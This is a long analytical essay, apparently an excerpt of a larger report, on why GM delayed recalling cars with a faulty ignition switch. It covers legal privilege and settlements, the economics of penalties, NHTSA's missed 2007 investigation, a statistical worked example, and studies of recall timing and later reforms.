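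GM also relied on privilege with its regulator. At the Senate hearing in July 2014, Senator Kelly Ayotte said that when NHTSA asked about fatal crashes, including one in December 2009, GM had cited attorney-client privilege or said it opted not to respond. Ayotte also blamed NHTSA for accepting such answers. According to the Center for Auto Safety, GM listed the component involved as "Unknown" in the case of the Georgia woman whose parents' lawsuit exposed the part change.

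Zitrin thought GM's lawyers had helped to keep the fault secret "case by case". The plaintiffs suing GM in federal court made a similar argument before Judge Furman. They wanted King & Spalding's papers, which the firm put at more than 91,000 pages, and relied on an exception to legal privilege for lawyers' work that furthers a crime or fraud. They had to show that GM had probably committed a crime or fraud, and that it had used these communications to further it. GM's deferred prosecution agreement established the first point, but Furman ruled against them on the second. He wrote that the settlements "may well have contributed to the delay", but he saw no evidence that GM had made them in order to hide the defect. The outside lawyers had advised GM to settle, and nobody at GM had seemed desperate to do so.

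Furman's distinction between effect and intent is sound, and he had access to most of the correspondence. But a harmful secret does owners the same damage whether or not anyone planned it. At the Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Millikin to recommend unsealing the settlements. Millikin refused, saying that government agencies already had them. The argument for confidentiality, and the reason courts encourage it, is that it helps victims get paid sooner. But a settlement could keep the victim's name and the sum private while still requiring the carmaker to send the technical facts to NHTSA.

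### What one lawsuit uncovered

The Georgia case went further than the others because the family sued and kept pressing. Their lawyer asked GM for records of other incidents connected with the loose key, and in January 2013 GM replied that it had found none. After a hearing in February, the judge demanded a more definite answer. GM then produced thousands of pages, including records of the two crashes it had settled in 2010 and 2011.

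One reason for the first answer was that GM and its lawyers treated the Georgia crash as a different kind of case. The car had been hit from the side, so no one expected the front airbag to inflate. In December 2012 a King & Spalding lawyer wrote that he was comfortable leaving out GM's airbag investigation if it was "separate and distinct". GM's engineers had connected the switch with the airbags that spring. Furman thought the lawyers had acted in good faith, though perhaps mistakenly, and the outside firm may not have known what the engineers knew. Even so, GM and its lawyers were still keeping the two issues separate at least seven months after the engineers had linked them.

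The family's expert then found the part change that GM's investigators had missed. He had no better access to the switch than they did, but his client would gain from an answer, and he compared the parts instead of asking the engineer responsible. GM's side called the news a "bombshell". GM also got the Indiana University study of the Wisconsin crash through an opponent. The study was publicly available, but according to Valukas, GM did not have it until 2012, when a plaintiff's expert included it in a report.

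Claims also prompted some action inside GM. King & Spalding sent its second warning on July 26, 2011, and GM's lawyers called their unusual meeting with Product Investigations the same month. Without the claims, probably no one would have called that meeting.

But GM also settled this lawsuit, as it had the earlier claims. It did so on September 9, 2013, before the court had ruled on the family's request for sanctions over the missing documents. King & Spalding had advised GM to settle because of the evidence about the switch. Other owners did not learn about the defect for another five months. In 2014 the parents sued again, accusing GM of fraudulent concealment (*Complaint*, 2014).

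### When does delay pay?

Economists often treat a penalty as a price that a firm multiplies by its chance of being caught. Let *C* be the cost that a carmaker avoids by delaying a recall, *p* the probability that someone catches it, and *F* the added penalty. Delay pays when

*C* > *p* × *F*.

The largest civil fine NHTSA could impose on GM in 2014 was $35 million. If a recall would cost, for illustration, $100 million, a firm that avoided it would save $100 million and lose $35 million even if it were certain to be caught, so the fine would not deter it. GM also forfeited $900 million to settle the criminal case. A penalty of that size would deter the firm once the chance of being caught exceeded 100/900, or about 11 percent.

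The $35 million fine was a record for a NHTSA recall investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, but it came to about $16 per recalled car. The law allowed fines of up to $7,000 per vehicle but capped the total. Without the cap, the maximum fine for the 2,190,934 vehicles would have been about $15.3 billion.

A firm that is caught usually has to carry out the recall anyway, so it doesn't keep the savings that the simple formula assumes. Delay then saves money only if *C* > *p* × (*C* + *F*), which lowers both thresholds. In a third case, the firm expects to recall the cars eventually and gains only by paying later. At an interest rate of 5 percent, putting off a $100 million recall for 20 months is worth about $8 million.

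| What the firm gains by waiting | Chance of being caught at which $35 million deters | Chance at which $900 million deters |
|---|---|---|
| It saves the whole cost, even if caught | Never | 11% |
| It saves the cost only if nobody catches it | 74% | 10% |
| It pays the same cost 20 months later | 22% | 0.9% |

The last row fits GM in 2012 and 2013 best, because the staff involved expected a recall sooner or later. GM would also have to send NHTSA a dated chronology, so it could not count on the delay going unnoticed. On these figures, a company weighing the expected costs should have hurried even if it faced only the small fine. GM still waited, which suggests that the people involved were not making this calculation.

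The model omits damages, which can exceed any fine. Nine settlements of $5 million would have cost more than the $41.3 million that GM expected to spend on its first recall. The model also omits lost sales and harm to the company's reputation. GM's 2009 bankruptcy, however, reduced the threat of damages by shielding the reorganized company from many older claims. The company let victims of earlier crashes apply to its compensation fund, but Millikin told the Senate that it would not waive the shield in court.

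Employees also do not bear the penalties imposed on their firm. Prosecutors charged no individual at GM, and Millikin confirmed that some of the employees GM dismissed had received pay or retirement benefits they had not already earned. A manager deciding whether to raise an alarm may worry more about the certainty of annoying colleagues than about a fine that shareholders will pay. A manager can also feel bound by conscience to raise it, as the Cobalt's vehicle performance manager did in 2005.

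A penalty can deter a firm only if the firm knows it has a choice to make. Until 2012 many at GM thought the problem with the key was only an inconvenience, so no penalty for hiding a deadly defect could deter them. Nor could GM have taken the $900 million penalty into account beforehand, because a late report was not in itself a crime and no one could have predicted the amount. Preet Bharara, the U.S. attorney who brought the case, called prosecution a "blunt hammer" for use when a company's own controls and its regulators have failed, according to Jennings and Trautman.

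### Can a repair become a confession?

A company may fear that improving a product will look like an admission that the old one was dangerous. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a firm takes a step after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the injured person cannot use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to let firms fix hazards without weakening their defense in court.

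The rule covers only steps taken after the injury in question. GM's stronger switch went into production in 2006, so the rule would have barred using it to prove a defect in a federal trial over the July 2005 crash in Maryland, but not in one over the Georgia crash, which happened years after the change. A court can also admit a later repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the firm disputes the point, proving that a safer design was possible. Because the rule governs only what a jury hears, it does not limit what a lawyer can demand before trial. Federal appeals courts have generally read it as covering the repair itself and not the tests and memos that led to the repair.

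State courts have their own versions of Rule 407. In a 1974 case against International Harvester, California's highest court refused to apply that state's rule to claims of a defective product. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and invite many more lawsuits, just to keep one piece of evidence out of court. GM did improve its switch without waiting for legal protection, but only in new cars. Rule 407 offers little help to a firm that does this, because anyone later hurt in an older car can use the change as evidence. That is reasonable, since the firm can avoid the problem by recalling the older cars as well.

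Nothing suggests that DeGiorgio kept the old part number because of this rule or any other. If he had recorded the change properly, lawyers for later victims would have had a useful exhibit, and GM's own investigators would have had the answer in 2007.

### Does liability discourage firms from finding out?

Some people argue that lawsuits make products safer because a firm that must pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Others argue that lawsuits penalize firms for knowing about dangers. A jury is more likely to award punitive damages if it sees a memo proving that the firm knew, so a cautious firm may prefer not to write the memo or run the test. Ivey's estimate and the DaimlerChrysler survey both support the second view.

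But ignorance gave GM limited protection. GM settled the 2010 and 2011 claims while its engineers were still guessing at the cause, and its outside lawyers treated the lack of an explanation as a weakness. They also based their warnings on how GM had handled its investigation, so the delay in investigating increased the company's exposure. Liability discourages inquiry most when a firm faces few claims and a test might bring more. Once claims are arriving anyway, refusing to investigate mainly hurts the firm's defence.

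Legal privilege can also make it safer for a company to investigate itself. Steptoe's *Judge Furman Allows GM to Withhold Jenner & Block Interview Notes* reported that in January 2015 Furman let GM withhold the notes of Valukas's interviews. The plaintiffs had objected that GM commissioned the interviews to fix its recall process and reassure the public, not mainly to get legal advice. Furman held that legal advice need not be the only purpose. GM had already given the finished report to Congress and prosecutors, so the public got the findings while the witnesses' words stayed private. That arrangement was better than the airbag settlements, which kept both private.

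The evidence from GM suggests that lawsuits were better at uncovering facts than at frightening the company into a recall. They caused delay mainly through secrecy and because the lawyers were answering a narrow question. Higher damages would not have fixed either problem. Millikin, the general counsel, changed the question in 2014 by requiring lawyers to bring him every case involving a death or serious injury before GM settles it or goes to trial, and to flag any unresolved engineering issue. Under that rule, the Tennessee crash would have reached him in 2010. He would still have needed to press the engineers for an answer, and nobody outside GM would have known that he had asked.

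## Was the evidence too ambiguous to act on?

A firm that waited too long can argue that its evidence was too ambiguous to act on. Takata can't argue this about the inflators that burst in its own laboratory, because it hid those results. GM's investigators have a better defense, since until 2012 they had a few dozen scattered crashes and no agreed explanation. NHTSA also missed the defect, even though it held much of the same crash data and had no product to defend.

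### What NHTSA had in its files

From May 2014 to April 2015, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined why NHTSA had missed the switch defect. Its auditors reviewed the agency's database, crash reports and the documents it had given Congress. They interviewed managers and screeners, watched staff sort complaints, attended the meetings where officials chose what to investigate, and consulted academic statisticians. They did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it should have, so their findings cannot establish how to divide the blame between the two.

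NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models between January 2003 and the first recall in February 2014. These covered every kind of fault, and only 72 mentioned an injury and three a death. A few described the defect exactly. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of a letter telling GM that the slightest touch on the key shut off her car. "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," she wrote. Other complaints were nearly useless, such as one that reported a wrecked Cobalt, an injury and airbags that had not inflated, but did not mention which side of the car had been hit.

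Poor filing scattered useful reports across different categories. When an Ion shut off at 65 miles an hour, NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint partly under headlight switches. GM put one employee's account of a knee stalling a Cobalt under "engine" and a similar account about a Pontiac under "electrical". Scovel, the inspector general, told the Senate that GM's coding may have masked trends. GM also coded the fatal Wisconsin crash as involving none of the listed systems, although the file contained a report in which the state trooper blamed the switch.

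A single NHTSA employee did the first screening, which set aside about 90 percent of complaints. In 2014 about 330 complaints arrived each working day, and he spent roughly half his time on other duties, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. This workload does little to excuse the agency's early mistakes, because NHTSA introduced the single first reader only in October 2010, and the daily load was lower in 2013, at 214 complaints.

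The screening did fail in 2013, however. NHTSA began requiring screeners to note their reasons that year, and between then and the recall it received 926 complaints about the affected models. The first reader forwarded 27 of them, or 3 percent, to the specialists. He did not forward complaints that he thought an existing recall had dealt with, so he may have left out some because of the 2010 power steering recall. Eleven of the 27 alleged that front airbags had failed to inflate, and the specialists closed them as "minimal hazard" or "no actionable trend indicated".

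NHTSA had adopted those two phrases for rejected investigation proposals after a critical audit in 2011, according to Scovel (2014), in *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*. The phrases did little to explain the agency's decisions. In 2013 it declined to investigate 32 of 56 proposals on cars and other light vehicles, and it documented no justification for 18 of them.

### The decision of November 2007

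NHTSA's best chance to act came in 2007. That March an analyst flagged airbag failures in Cobalts, after a search had turned up 43 possible cases. Staff raised the issue with GM but did not ask the company to follow up. In September the chief of the Defects Assessment Division, which proposes investigations, asked colleagues to open one on Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. He saw a pattern going back to early 2005, although GM had indicated that it saw none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Pattern' of problems seen in GM cars, but regulators declined to act* (2014). The Safety Record's *GM and NHTSA's "Magic Formula"* quotes him describing the pattern as one "that does not exist in their peers".

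In November a panel of officials rejected the proposal without recording why. David Friedman, NHTSA's acting head, later defended the decision to the Senate, saying that Cobalts and Ions had not stood out from similar cars in their rate of injury crashes in which airbags did not deploy (*Statement of the Honorable David Friedman*, 2014). He told the House that the Cobalt was "a little bit above average" and that several other models were much worse. He and the division chief therefore disagreed about how these cars compared with similar ones.

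The circumstances of the crashes also seemed to explain why the airbags had not deployed. NHTSA had studied two fatal Cobalt crashes in depth, and in both the people who died had not worn seat belts and the car had left the road and hit trees. Airbag systems of that generation sometimes do not inflate the bag in such crashes, because an inflating bag can injure someone who has already been thrown toward it. NHTSA's staff also believed that an airbag could still deploy for up to 60 seconds after losing power, because it stores its own energy. They based this belief on earlier airbags, and GM service literature that the agency found later seemed to confirm it.

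Each of these reasons was reasonable, but a car's leaving the road did not show whether the car was sound or defective. Bumps and small impacts can keep a working airbag system from deploying, and they can also shake a loose key out of Run. General Motors noted on its recall slides in 2013 that every car on its list of failures had left the road. The data recorders provided better evidence, since those in both Cobalts had recorded the switch in Accessory. NHTSA's staff knew that crashes often cut the power and did not find this reading remarkable. But a crash that cuts the power does not normally turn the key, so the reading needed a separate explanation.

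Indiana University Transportation Research Center's *On-Site Air Bag Non-Deployment Investigation* (2007), which NHTSA had paid for, named a moving ignition switch as one possible cause of the Wisconsin failure. NHTSA's crash investigators told the auditors that they had sent the report to the defects office in April 2007, seven months before the panel met. The office replied that its staff had not reviewed it. Friedman told the Senate that the final report was not ready in time, which is true only of a revision dated March 2008. A preliminary version had identified the yielding trees as the most likely cause. Two of the office's employees also read the file containing the trooper's report, but neither noted his conclusion.

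The agency's head of enforcement wanted to pursue the case, writing that it looked like "one we want to jump on". The office told a screener to watch for more crashes, but he left in 2008 and his chief did not reassign the job.

NHTSA's third in-depth study should have reopened the question. In the Pennsylvania crash of April 2009, a car in the wrong lane hit a Cobalt, so nobody could blame bumpy ground or trees. The car's recorder again showed the ignition in Accessory. Two employees of the defects office reviewed the findings in February 2010, and neither reported them. One told the auditors that screening was not his responsibility, and the other said he would have noted only problems with engines, drivetrains and speed control. That same month a screener considered reviving the 2007 proposal, but dropped the idea because the complaint rate had fallen.

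### Weak data or weak analysis?

NHTSA's failure is not good evidence that the data was ambiguous, because the auditors found weaknesses in its analysts' training and methods. The staff who interpreted the statistical tests had no background in statistics. Three screeners who handled airbag complaints had no training in airbags, and NHTSA had originally hired one of them to review child seats. One test gave different results when staff ran it again. Its developer said this should not happen with the same data, but managers did not see it as a problem.

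The tests also lacked a base case, an estimate of the results to expect if no car had a defect. Some model always has the most complaints, and without a base case an analyst cannot tell whether that model's score is unusual or whether luck alone would produce one like it every year.

NHTSA's 2011 ranking of 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems justified a closer look at the Cobalt but could not establish a defect. The Cobalt came 15th for consumer complaints, fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries. But if all 22 models were equally safe and equally common, each would still have an 18 percent chance of ranking in the top four on a given measure and a 9 percent chance of ranking in the top two. The auditors also wrote of high "numbers" of incidents, and if these were raw counts, a popular car would rank high even if it were no more dangerous than the others.

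The 2007 comparison with similar cars had a different weakness. Most models have some crashes in which the airbags correctly do not deploy. If these make up most of the non-deployments, a deadly fault in one model may barely raise its overall non-deployment rate. Rivals with high rates may also have defects. A better test would have counted only crashes in which the recorder showed the ignition in Accessory or Off, for both the Cobalt and other cars.

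NHTSA had often opened investigations with less evidence. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, compared the Cobalt with 39 airbag investigations the agency had opened and concluded that it had far more detailed information on the Cobalt than on other defects it chose to investigate (Ditlow, 2014). Friedman himself told the House that NHTSA had sometimes opened a case after a single incident. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's majority staff found that NHTSA had "ample information" to identify a potential defect by 2007 (*Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2014).

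NHTSA eventually accepted much of this criticism. In April 2014 Friedman said he knew of nothing to suggest that the agency had failed in its mission. A year later NHTSA admitted that it had "discounted or not fully investigated" other explanations for the failures, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*. Its staff had not realized that turning the switch to Accessory left the airbags without power, the National Law Review reported. NHTSA also said that GM had hidden information the agency needed.

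The comparison therefore shows that an organization can miss a defect even when it has no product to defend, but it is weak evidence that nobody could have recognized the defect from the data. NHTSA was also not a fully independent check on GM. It did not know about the switch's failed torque tests or the secret part change, and when it asked GM about a pattern, GM said it saw none.

NHTSA also had a reputation to protect. One of its division chiefs told the auditors that opening investigations that ended without a recall could hurt the agency's credibility with carmakers. About 70 percent of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls. An office whose investigations lead to recalls that often is probably turning down many cases it should investigate.

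### A worked example

A standard statistical test can miss a serious danger, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst follows 200 car models. Even in a model without a defect, airbags fail to inflate in an average of two crashes a year. Twenty of the models have a defect that raises the average to five. This year one model has five such crashes, and the analyst has to decide whether to worry.

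The usual test asks how often a sound model would do this badly by chance. For rare, independent events with an average of *m*, the probability of exactly *k* is

*m*^*k* × *e*^(−*m*) / *k*!

With *m* = 2, the probabilities of zero to four crashes add up to 94.7 percent, which leaves 5.3 percent for five or more. An analyst who acts only on results with a probability below 5 percent would not report five crashes as significant.

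But the analyst really needs to know how many of the models with five crashes are defective.

| | Models | Chance of exactly five crashes | Models expected to have five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 180 | 3.6% | 6.5 |
| Defective | 20 | 17.5% | 3.5 |

About ten models would have five crashes, and on average 3.5 of them would be defective. A model with five crashes therefore has about a 35 percent chance of a dangerous defect, even though the test found nothing significant. Recalling all ten would be wasteful because six or seven are sound, but inspecting them all would be sensible if missing a defect costs more than about three times as much as an inspection. GM's inspection took a day at a salvage yard and required a fish scale.

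The result depends heavily on the starting estimate, or prior. If only 1 percent of models were defective, five crashes would raise the probability of a defect to about 5 percent. If engineers already put the probability at 50 percent, the same crashes would raise it to 83 percent. GM's staff had grounds for a high prior because some knew that the switch turned too easily and some knew that turning it out of Run shut down the airbag module. They would have learned more by combining those two facts than by waiting for another year of crashes.

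Waiting another year would help the analyst too. If the model had five crashes again, the probability of a defect would rise from 35 to 72 percent. The standard test would also give a clear result, since the chance of ten or more crashes when four are expected is only 0.8 percent. But if the model is defective, people would have no airbag in about three more crashes during that year.

### How sound cars hid the faulty ones

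Now suppose the carmaker quietly fixes the defect but keeps the old part number, as GM did. The analyst has no reason to separate the old cars from the new, so he or she counts them together. The table adds cars without the defect to the same invented model, and each group has exactly its average number of crashes.

| New cars for each old one | Crashes expected without a defect | Crashes observed | Chance of that many or more by luck | Probability of a defect (prior 10%) |
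|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5.3% | 35% |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 11% | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 18% | 16% |

The old cars are as dangerous in the last row as in the first, but the new ones add crashes unrelated to the defect, which makes the excess of three harder to see. The analyst could find it by sorting the cars by build date, but would need some reason to try that. NHTSA's 2011 ranking had this problem because it combined Cobalts from 2005 to 2010, many of which had the stronger switch.

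At GM, the cars without the defect probably did more harm by seeming to disprove the correct theory, that the switch caused the failures. Cobalts from 2008 onward had no unexplained airbag failures, so if they had the same switch as the older cars, the switch was unlikely to be the cause. This reasoning was valid, but the cars did not all have the same switch. General Motors (2014) wrote on one set of slides that every model year used the same part number. On another set, it wrote that the switches had "the same mechanical properties", which was false and contradicted other slides in that set.

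The Ion data misled investigators for a different reason. GM's slides from late 2013 listed 23 alleged airbag failures in Cobalts and G5s but only two in Ions. The Ion had the same switch, but it left no recorder data to confirm such cases. General Motors' *2003-2007 Ion, HHR, Solstice, Sky, Opel GT, G2X Ignition Switch* (2014) put the count of alleged failures at six for the Ion and related models.

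Some of GM's evidence remained puzzling even after the company knew the cause. Reports of possible key trouble fell from 19.6 per 100,000 cars a year for the 2005 model to 7.4 for the 2006 model, before GM is thought to have started fitting the new switch. Four of the five airbag failures in 2007 models involved cars that GM believed it had built after the change. Of the 22 Cobalts and G5s with a recorded switch position, eight had the switch in Run. The rate of airbag failures also dropped from 0.86 per 100,000 cars a year in 2005–2008 to 0.20 in 2009–2013, even though loose switches don't tighten with age. This may have been because people reported fewer crashes as the cars got older.

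GM did not have to explain every crash before acting, though a fair-minded investigator could have found the evidence confusing. Whatever happened in the eight cars with the switch in Run, the switch in the other 14 had been in Accessory or Off, where the airbags could not work.

### A pattern, a likely defect and a proven cause

GM and NHTSA both made the evidence seem weaker than it was by demanding more proof than the decision at hand required. A suspicious pattern justifies a test, and a likely defect justifies a warning. Engineers need a proven root cause mainly to design the repair and decide exactly which cars should get it.

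| Standard | What it takes | What it justifies | When GM arguably met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious pattern | More failures than expected, or failures that share an odd feature | Inspections, tests and questions to suppliers | 2007 |
| Likely defect | A plausible mechanism, with evidence that it probably operates in real cars | Telling NHTSA, warning owners and starting a recall | May 2012 at the latest |
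| Proven root cause | An account of what failed, why, and in which cars | A final remedy and the exact limits of the recall | Between April and October 2013 |

NHTSA's staff disagreed about these standards. Its lawyers told the auditors that to force a recall, the agency had to show that a fault was severe and either that it was frequent or what its root cause was. The chief of the Defects Assessment Division wanted severity, frequency and a root cause before even proposing an investigation, which was more than the lawyers said a recall required. His director thought a root cause was unnecessary. Screeners had to guess how much evidence they needed, and one froze a brake part to see how ice affected it.

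Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, criticized the agency for requiring a trend when neither the law nor the regulations demand one (*Statement by Joan Claybrook on the GM/NHTSA Cobalt Investigations*, 2014). She is right, and not requiring a trend is sensible for severe faults, since a trend in fatal crashes appears only after several people have died.

GM made the same mistake after May 2012, when it delayed a recall until it had fully identified the root cause. Yet in 2002 it had recalled trucks for an airbag fault after only nine reports from about two years of use, while taking no action on a smaller truck with a single report. The Cobalt's rate from 2005 to 2008 was higher than that of the recalled trucks, and nine of the crashes on GM's later list had happened by August 2007. GM may not have heard of all nine by then, and it had identified an electrical fault in the trucks. But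 judging by the 2002 recall, the number of crashes was not too small to act on.

### What survives hindsight

People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Valukas, Congress and the auditors started from a known defect and looked back for signs of it, while NHTSA's staff had to find those signs among all the other reports coming in. In about a decade the agency received 1.6 million records and opened 1,060 defect investigations, roughly one for every 1,500 records. Its panels turned down about half of the proposals that reached them, and the public rarely hears about rejected proposals where an investigation would have found no defect.

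Acting on every weak signal would also lead to needless recalls, which waste carmakers' money and owners' time. Owners who receive too many notices may start to ignore them, including the ones that could save their lives.

The objection weakens some of the evidence against GM and NHTSA. The 9,266 complaints look damning only in hindsight, when we know which few were relevant. The objection also applies to raw counts of fatal crashes in which airbags did not deploy, such as the one in Friedman Research's *Airbag Non-Deployment in Fatal 2003-2007 Saturn Ion and 2005-2007 Chevrolet Cobalt Crashes*, which analyzed federal records for the Center for Auto Safety. Airbags are not supposed to deploy in many fatal crashes, so a count means little without the same count for other cars.

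But several people saw the danger without the benefit of hindsight. After an Ion crashed in Pennsylvania in January 2004, an investigator working for NHTSA concluded that its airbags "probably should have deployed", according to the Center for Auto Safety. The Wisconsin trooper searched NHTSA's public website in early 2007, found five complaints about Cobalts switching off on the road, and connected them with the airbags. NHTSA's own division chief saw a pattern that September.

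GM also had evidence that did not depend on crash statistics, including its early torque readings and the design of its own airbag module. The strongest came from a simple test in May 2012, when GM's engineers measured switches in a salvage yard that held 44 cars of the relevant models. They calculated with 99 percent confidence that the average torque of the older and newer switches differed by between 0.9 and 10.7 N-cm. The range is wide but excludes zero, and the engineers got it in a day. GM could have measured the older cars at any time after 2005, when two of its safety executives found that a knee could switch off a Cobalt. Hindsight bias is a good reason to forgive investigators who misread the crashes in 2007, but a much weaker excuse for not testing the switch.

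GM can hardly claim the evidence was ambiguous after May 2012, though some of its decision makers may have seen less of it than their staff did. MPR News reported that Valukas found nobody immediately told the recall committee about the fatal accidents.

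## Were these cases typical, and do carmakers now act sooner?

The GM and Takata cases are famous because they went badly, so they don't show how carmakers usually behave. Studies of hundreds or thousands of recalls are better evidence, and they suggest that delays of a year or more are common but delays of a decade are not. Carmakers have issued many more recalls since 2014, but it is much less clear whether they also decide sooner.

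### How long carmakers usually take

The best evidence comes from the chronologies that carmakers file with their recall reports. In *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) coded these documents for 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers between 2009 and 2018, comparing the date the firm became aware of each defect with the date it decided on a recall. A senior official in NHTSA's recall division told them that the agency did not have this information in a form it could analyze, so the agency had no ready way to compare firms' delays when policing late recalls.

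In *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) used the same dates for recalls linked to 577 investigations that NHTSA closed between 2009 and May 2021. On average, the recall came 579 days, or about 19 months, after the carmaker became aware of the defect. The standard deviation was 646 days. Since a delay can hardly be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average suggests that a minority of delays were very long and that most of the recalls probably came sooner than the average.

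These recalls are not typical either, because each was tied to an investigation and most recalls are not. A carmaker that deals with a fault promptly gives NHTSA little reason to investigate, so 19 months probably overstates the normal delay. On the other hand, the carmaker writes the chronology and can make the delay look shorter by choosing a late date for when it learned of the fault. Of the 577 investigations, 268 ended without a recall, and if some of those involved real defects, their delays are missing from the average.

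GM's delay over the ignition switch was still unusually long. In October 2004 it logged a Cobalt key that might turn while driving, and it took 3,388 days to issue its first recall notice, nearly six times the average. The last 626 of those days, after the salvage-yard tests of May 2012, were close to the average for the whole process. Carmakers fairly often spend a year and a half on a problem, but GM spent that long after its engineers had found the answer.

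Takata is harder to place on this scale. It falsified test results, so its chronology is of little use as data. Hidden defects also enter the figures only after someone exposes them.

### Which recalls come late

Damavandi and Astvansh also summarize a study by Ni and Huang (2018), which measured the time from a carmaker's discovery of a defect to its notice to NHTSA in 1,251 recalls from 2000 to 2012. Carmakers with more past recalls gave notice sooner. Notice took longer when an outsider had reported the problem, a supplier was responsible for it, the fault lay in the design, or it affected more models. The ignition switch had at least three of these four features. Arguably a supplier was also responsible, since Delphi made the switch, although GM had approved it below specification.

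Eilert and colleagues (2017) examined 381 NHTSA investigations from 1999 to 2012 and measured the time from the opening of each investigation to the recall. Carmakers took longer when the defect was more severe. Severe defects may bring more lawsuits or need more careful engineering, and the study does not distinguish between these explanations. Investors reacted worse to recalls that had taken longer. But the study excludes any delay before NHTSA opened an investigation. The agency never opened one into the Cobalt's airbags before GM's recall, so this measure would have missed the worst part of GM's delay.

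GM and Takata both recalled cars in installments, and other companies have done the same. Pupovac and colleagues (2022) examined 378 large recalls from 2006 to 2017 and found that carmakers were more likely to split a recall when it affected more vehicles.

### Do carmakers gain by waiting?

A carmaker might hold back a recall until a rival has announced one. Roddel (2021), writing for the University of Notre Dame, described research by Mukherjee and colleagues on 3,117 recalls between 1966 and 2013. About 73 percent of the recalls fell into clusters, in which one firm announced a recall and others soon followed. The first firm in a cluster had a share price drop up to 67 percent larger than those of the firms that followed.

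That gives executives a motive to wait, but timing alone cannot show that they acted on it. One faulty part from a shared supplier can lead several carmakers to recall cars at once, as Takata's inflators did. Engineers may also check their own cars after hearing about a competitor's problem. The clusters lasted 34 days on average, so waiting for a rival is more likely to explain a delay of weeks than one of years. *Recall Campaign Timing*, which covers recalls from 2010 to 2015, also reports that carmakers benefit from recalling after competitors, though they benefit less the longer they wait.

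*Before It's Too Late* models a carmaker that cares only about profit, with supporting evidence from the car industry. Such a firm considers delay when it notices the defect early in the product's life and when bad publicity would hurt sales more. When a defect is found early, fewer cars need repair, but most of the sales are still to come, so the firm has more to lose from an announcement. GM's engineers noticed the loose key around the launch of both the Ion and the Cobalt.

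Researchers disagree about how much carmakers fear NHTSA. Colak and Bray (2016) analyzed complaints about 49 brands owned by 17 firms, using a model in which the carmaker and the regulator each anticipate the other's moves. They concluded that carmakers start recalls to stop further complaints about a defect, not to preempt a government-ordered recall. If they are right, a tougher NHTSA would speed up recalls less than its supporters hope. But Singh (2021), in *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect*, found that carmakers do act in anticipation of the regulator. Singh and Grewal (2023) studied 678 recalls and found that carmakers that spent more on lobbying the regulator had fewer recalls, both voluntary and forced. This spending suggests that carmakers care what the regulator does.

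Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang (2020) argue in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* that a regulator's openness may also encourage concealment. NHTSA announces its investigations when it opens them, while its British counterpart announces a defect only after confirming it. In their model, a carmaker must decide whether to report private evidence of a possible defect. Under both policies, the carmaker hides a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm. Under the American policy, it also hides a possible defect that could do serious harm, because news of the investigation would cut sales even if the car turned out to be safe.

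Cho and his coauthors suggest that NHTSA investigate the most serious suspicions confidentially. The logic is sound, but the result comes from a model rather than recall records, and owners would keep driving a possibly deadly car while the regulator investigated. A faster investigation, which they also recommend, would reduce the damage to sales without keeping the suspicions from owners.

### What GM and Congress changed

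GM reorganized its safety work in 2014. It made Jeff Boyer head of vehicle safety worldwide, added 35 safety investigators and moved recall decisions to more senior executives. Through its Speak Up for Safety program, GM encouraged employees to report hazards and promised to recognize those who did. *GM Fined $35 Million for Ignition Recall Delay* reported that GM also agreed to give NHTSA full access to its internal defect investigations. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, GM also had to file reports and attend meetings so NHTSA could monitor its progress.

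Moving decisions upward was probably the least useful of these changes. For most of 2012 and 2013, the three vice presidents were not delaying the recall, because staff had not yet sent it to them. A single head of safety who can demand to see an unfinished case addresses that problem more directly. The new investigators could help recognize defects sooner if they can see warranty claims, crash reports and part changes together.

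Outside monitors add a check on disclosure. GM accepted one for three years under its deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors dropped the charge in 2018. Takata's 2015 consent order with NHTSA also provided for an independent monitor, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*. A monitor can check whether a firm follows its own procedures, but depends largely on what employees have written down or are willing to say.

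In December 2015 Congress raised the maximum civil fine and created a reward for whistleblowers. An employee or contractor of a carmaker, supplier or dealer can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money the government collects, if the information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. If the firm has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, whistleblowers must normally report the problem through it first, unless they have good reason to expect retaliation or to believe that the firm already knows.

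The reward changes an individual's incentives, which corporate fines do not. But it helps only when someone understands that the firm is hiding a danger. It would have been much more useful at Takata, where employees openly discussed false test data, than at GM before 2012.

### The first tests of the reforms

GM's behavior changed at once. It issued about 80 recalls in 2014, covering some 30 million vehicles worldwide, and the repairs eventually cost it billions of dollars, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Guide to Recent Automotive Industry Fines and Recalls*. On one day that June it recalled about eight million cars, some from the 1997 model year, most of them because the key could turn by accident. The surge shows that GM could find and report old faults once its executives wanted to, and suggests that many had gone unaddressed under its earlier process.

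GM was less willing to recall its pickup trucks and SUVs with Takata inflators. From 2016 it petitioned NHTSA for an exemption, arguing that its inflators had a different design and that none had ruptured on the road. NHTSA rejected the petitions in November 2020, after concluding from tests that years of heat and humidity could make these inflators burst too. GM disagreed with the finding but recalled 5.9 million vehicles, at an estimated cost of $1.2 billion.

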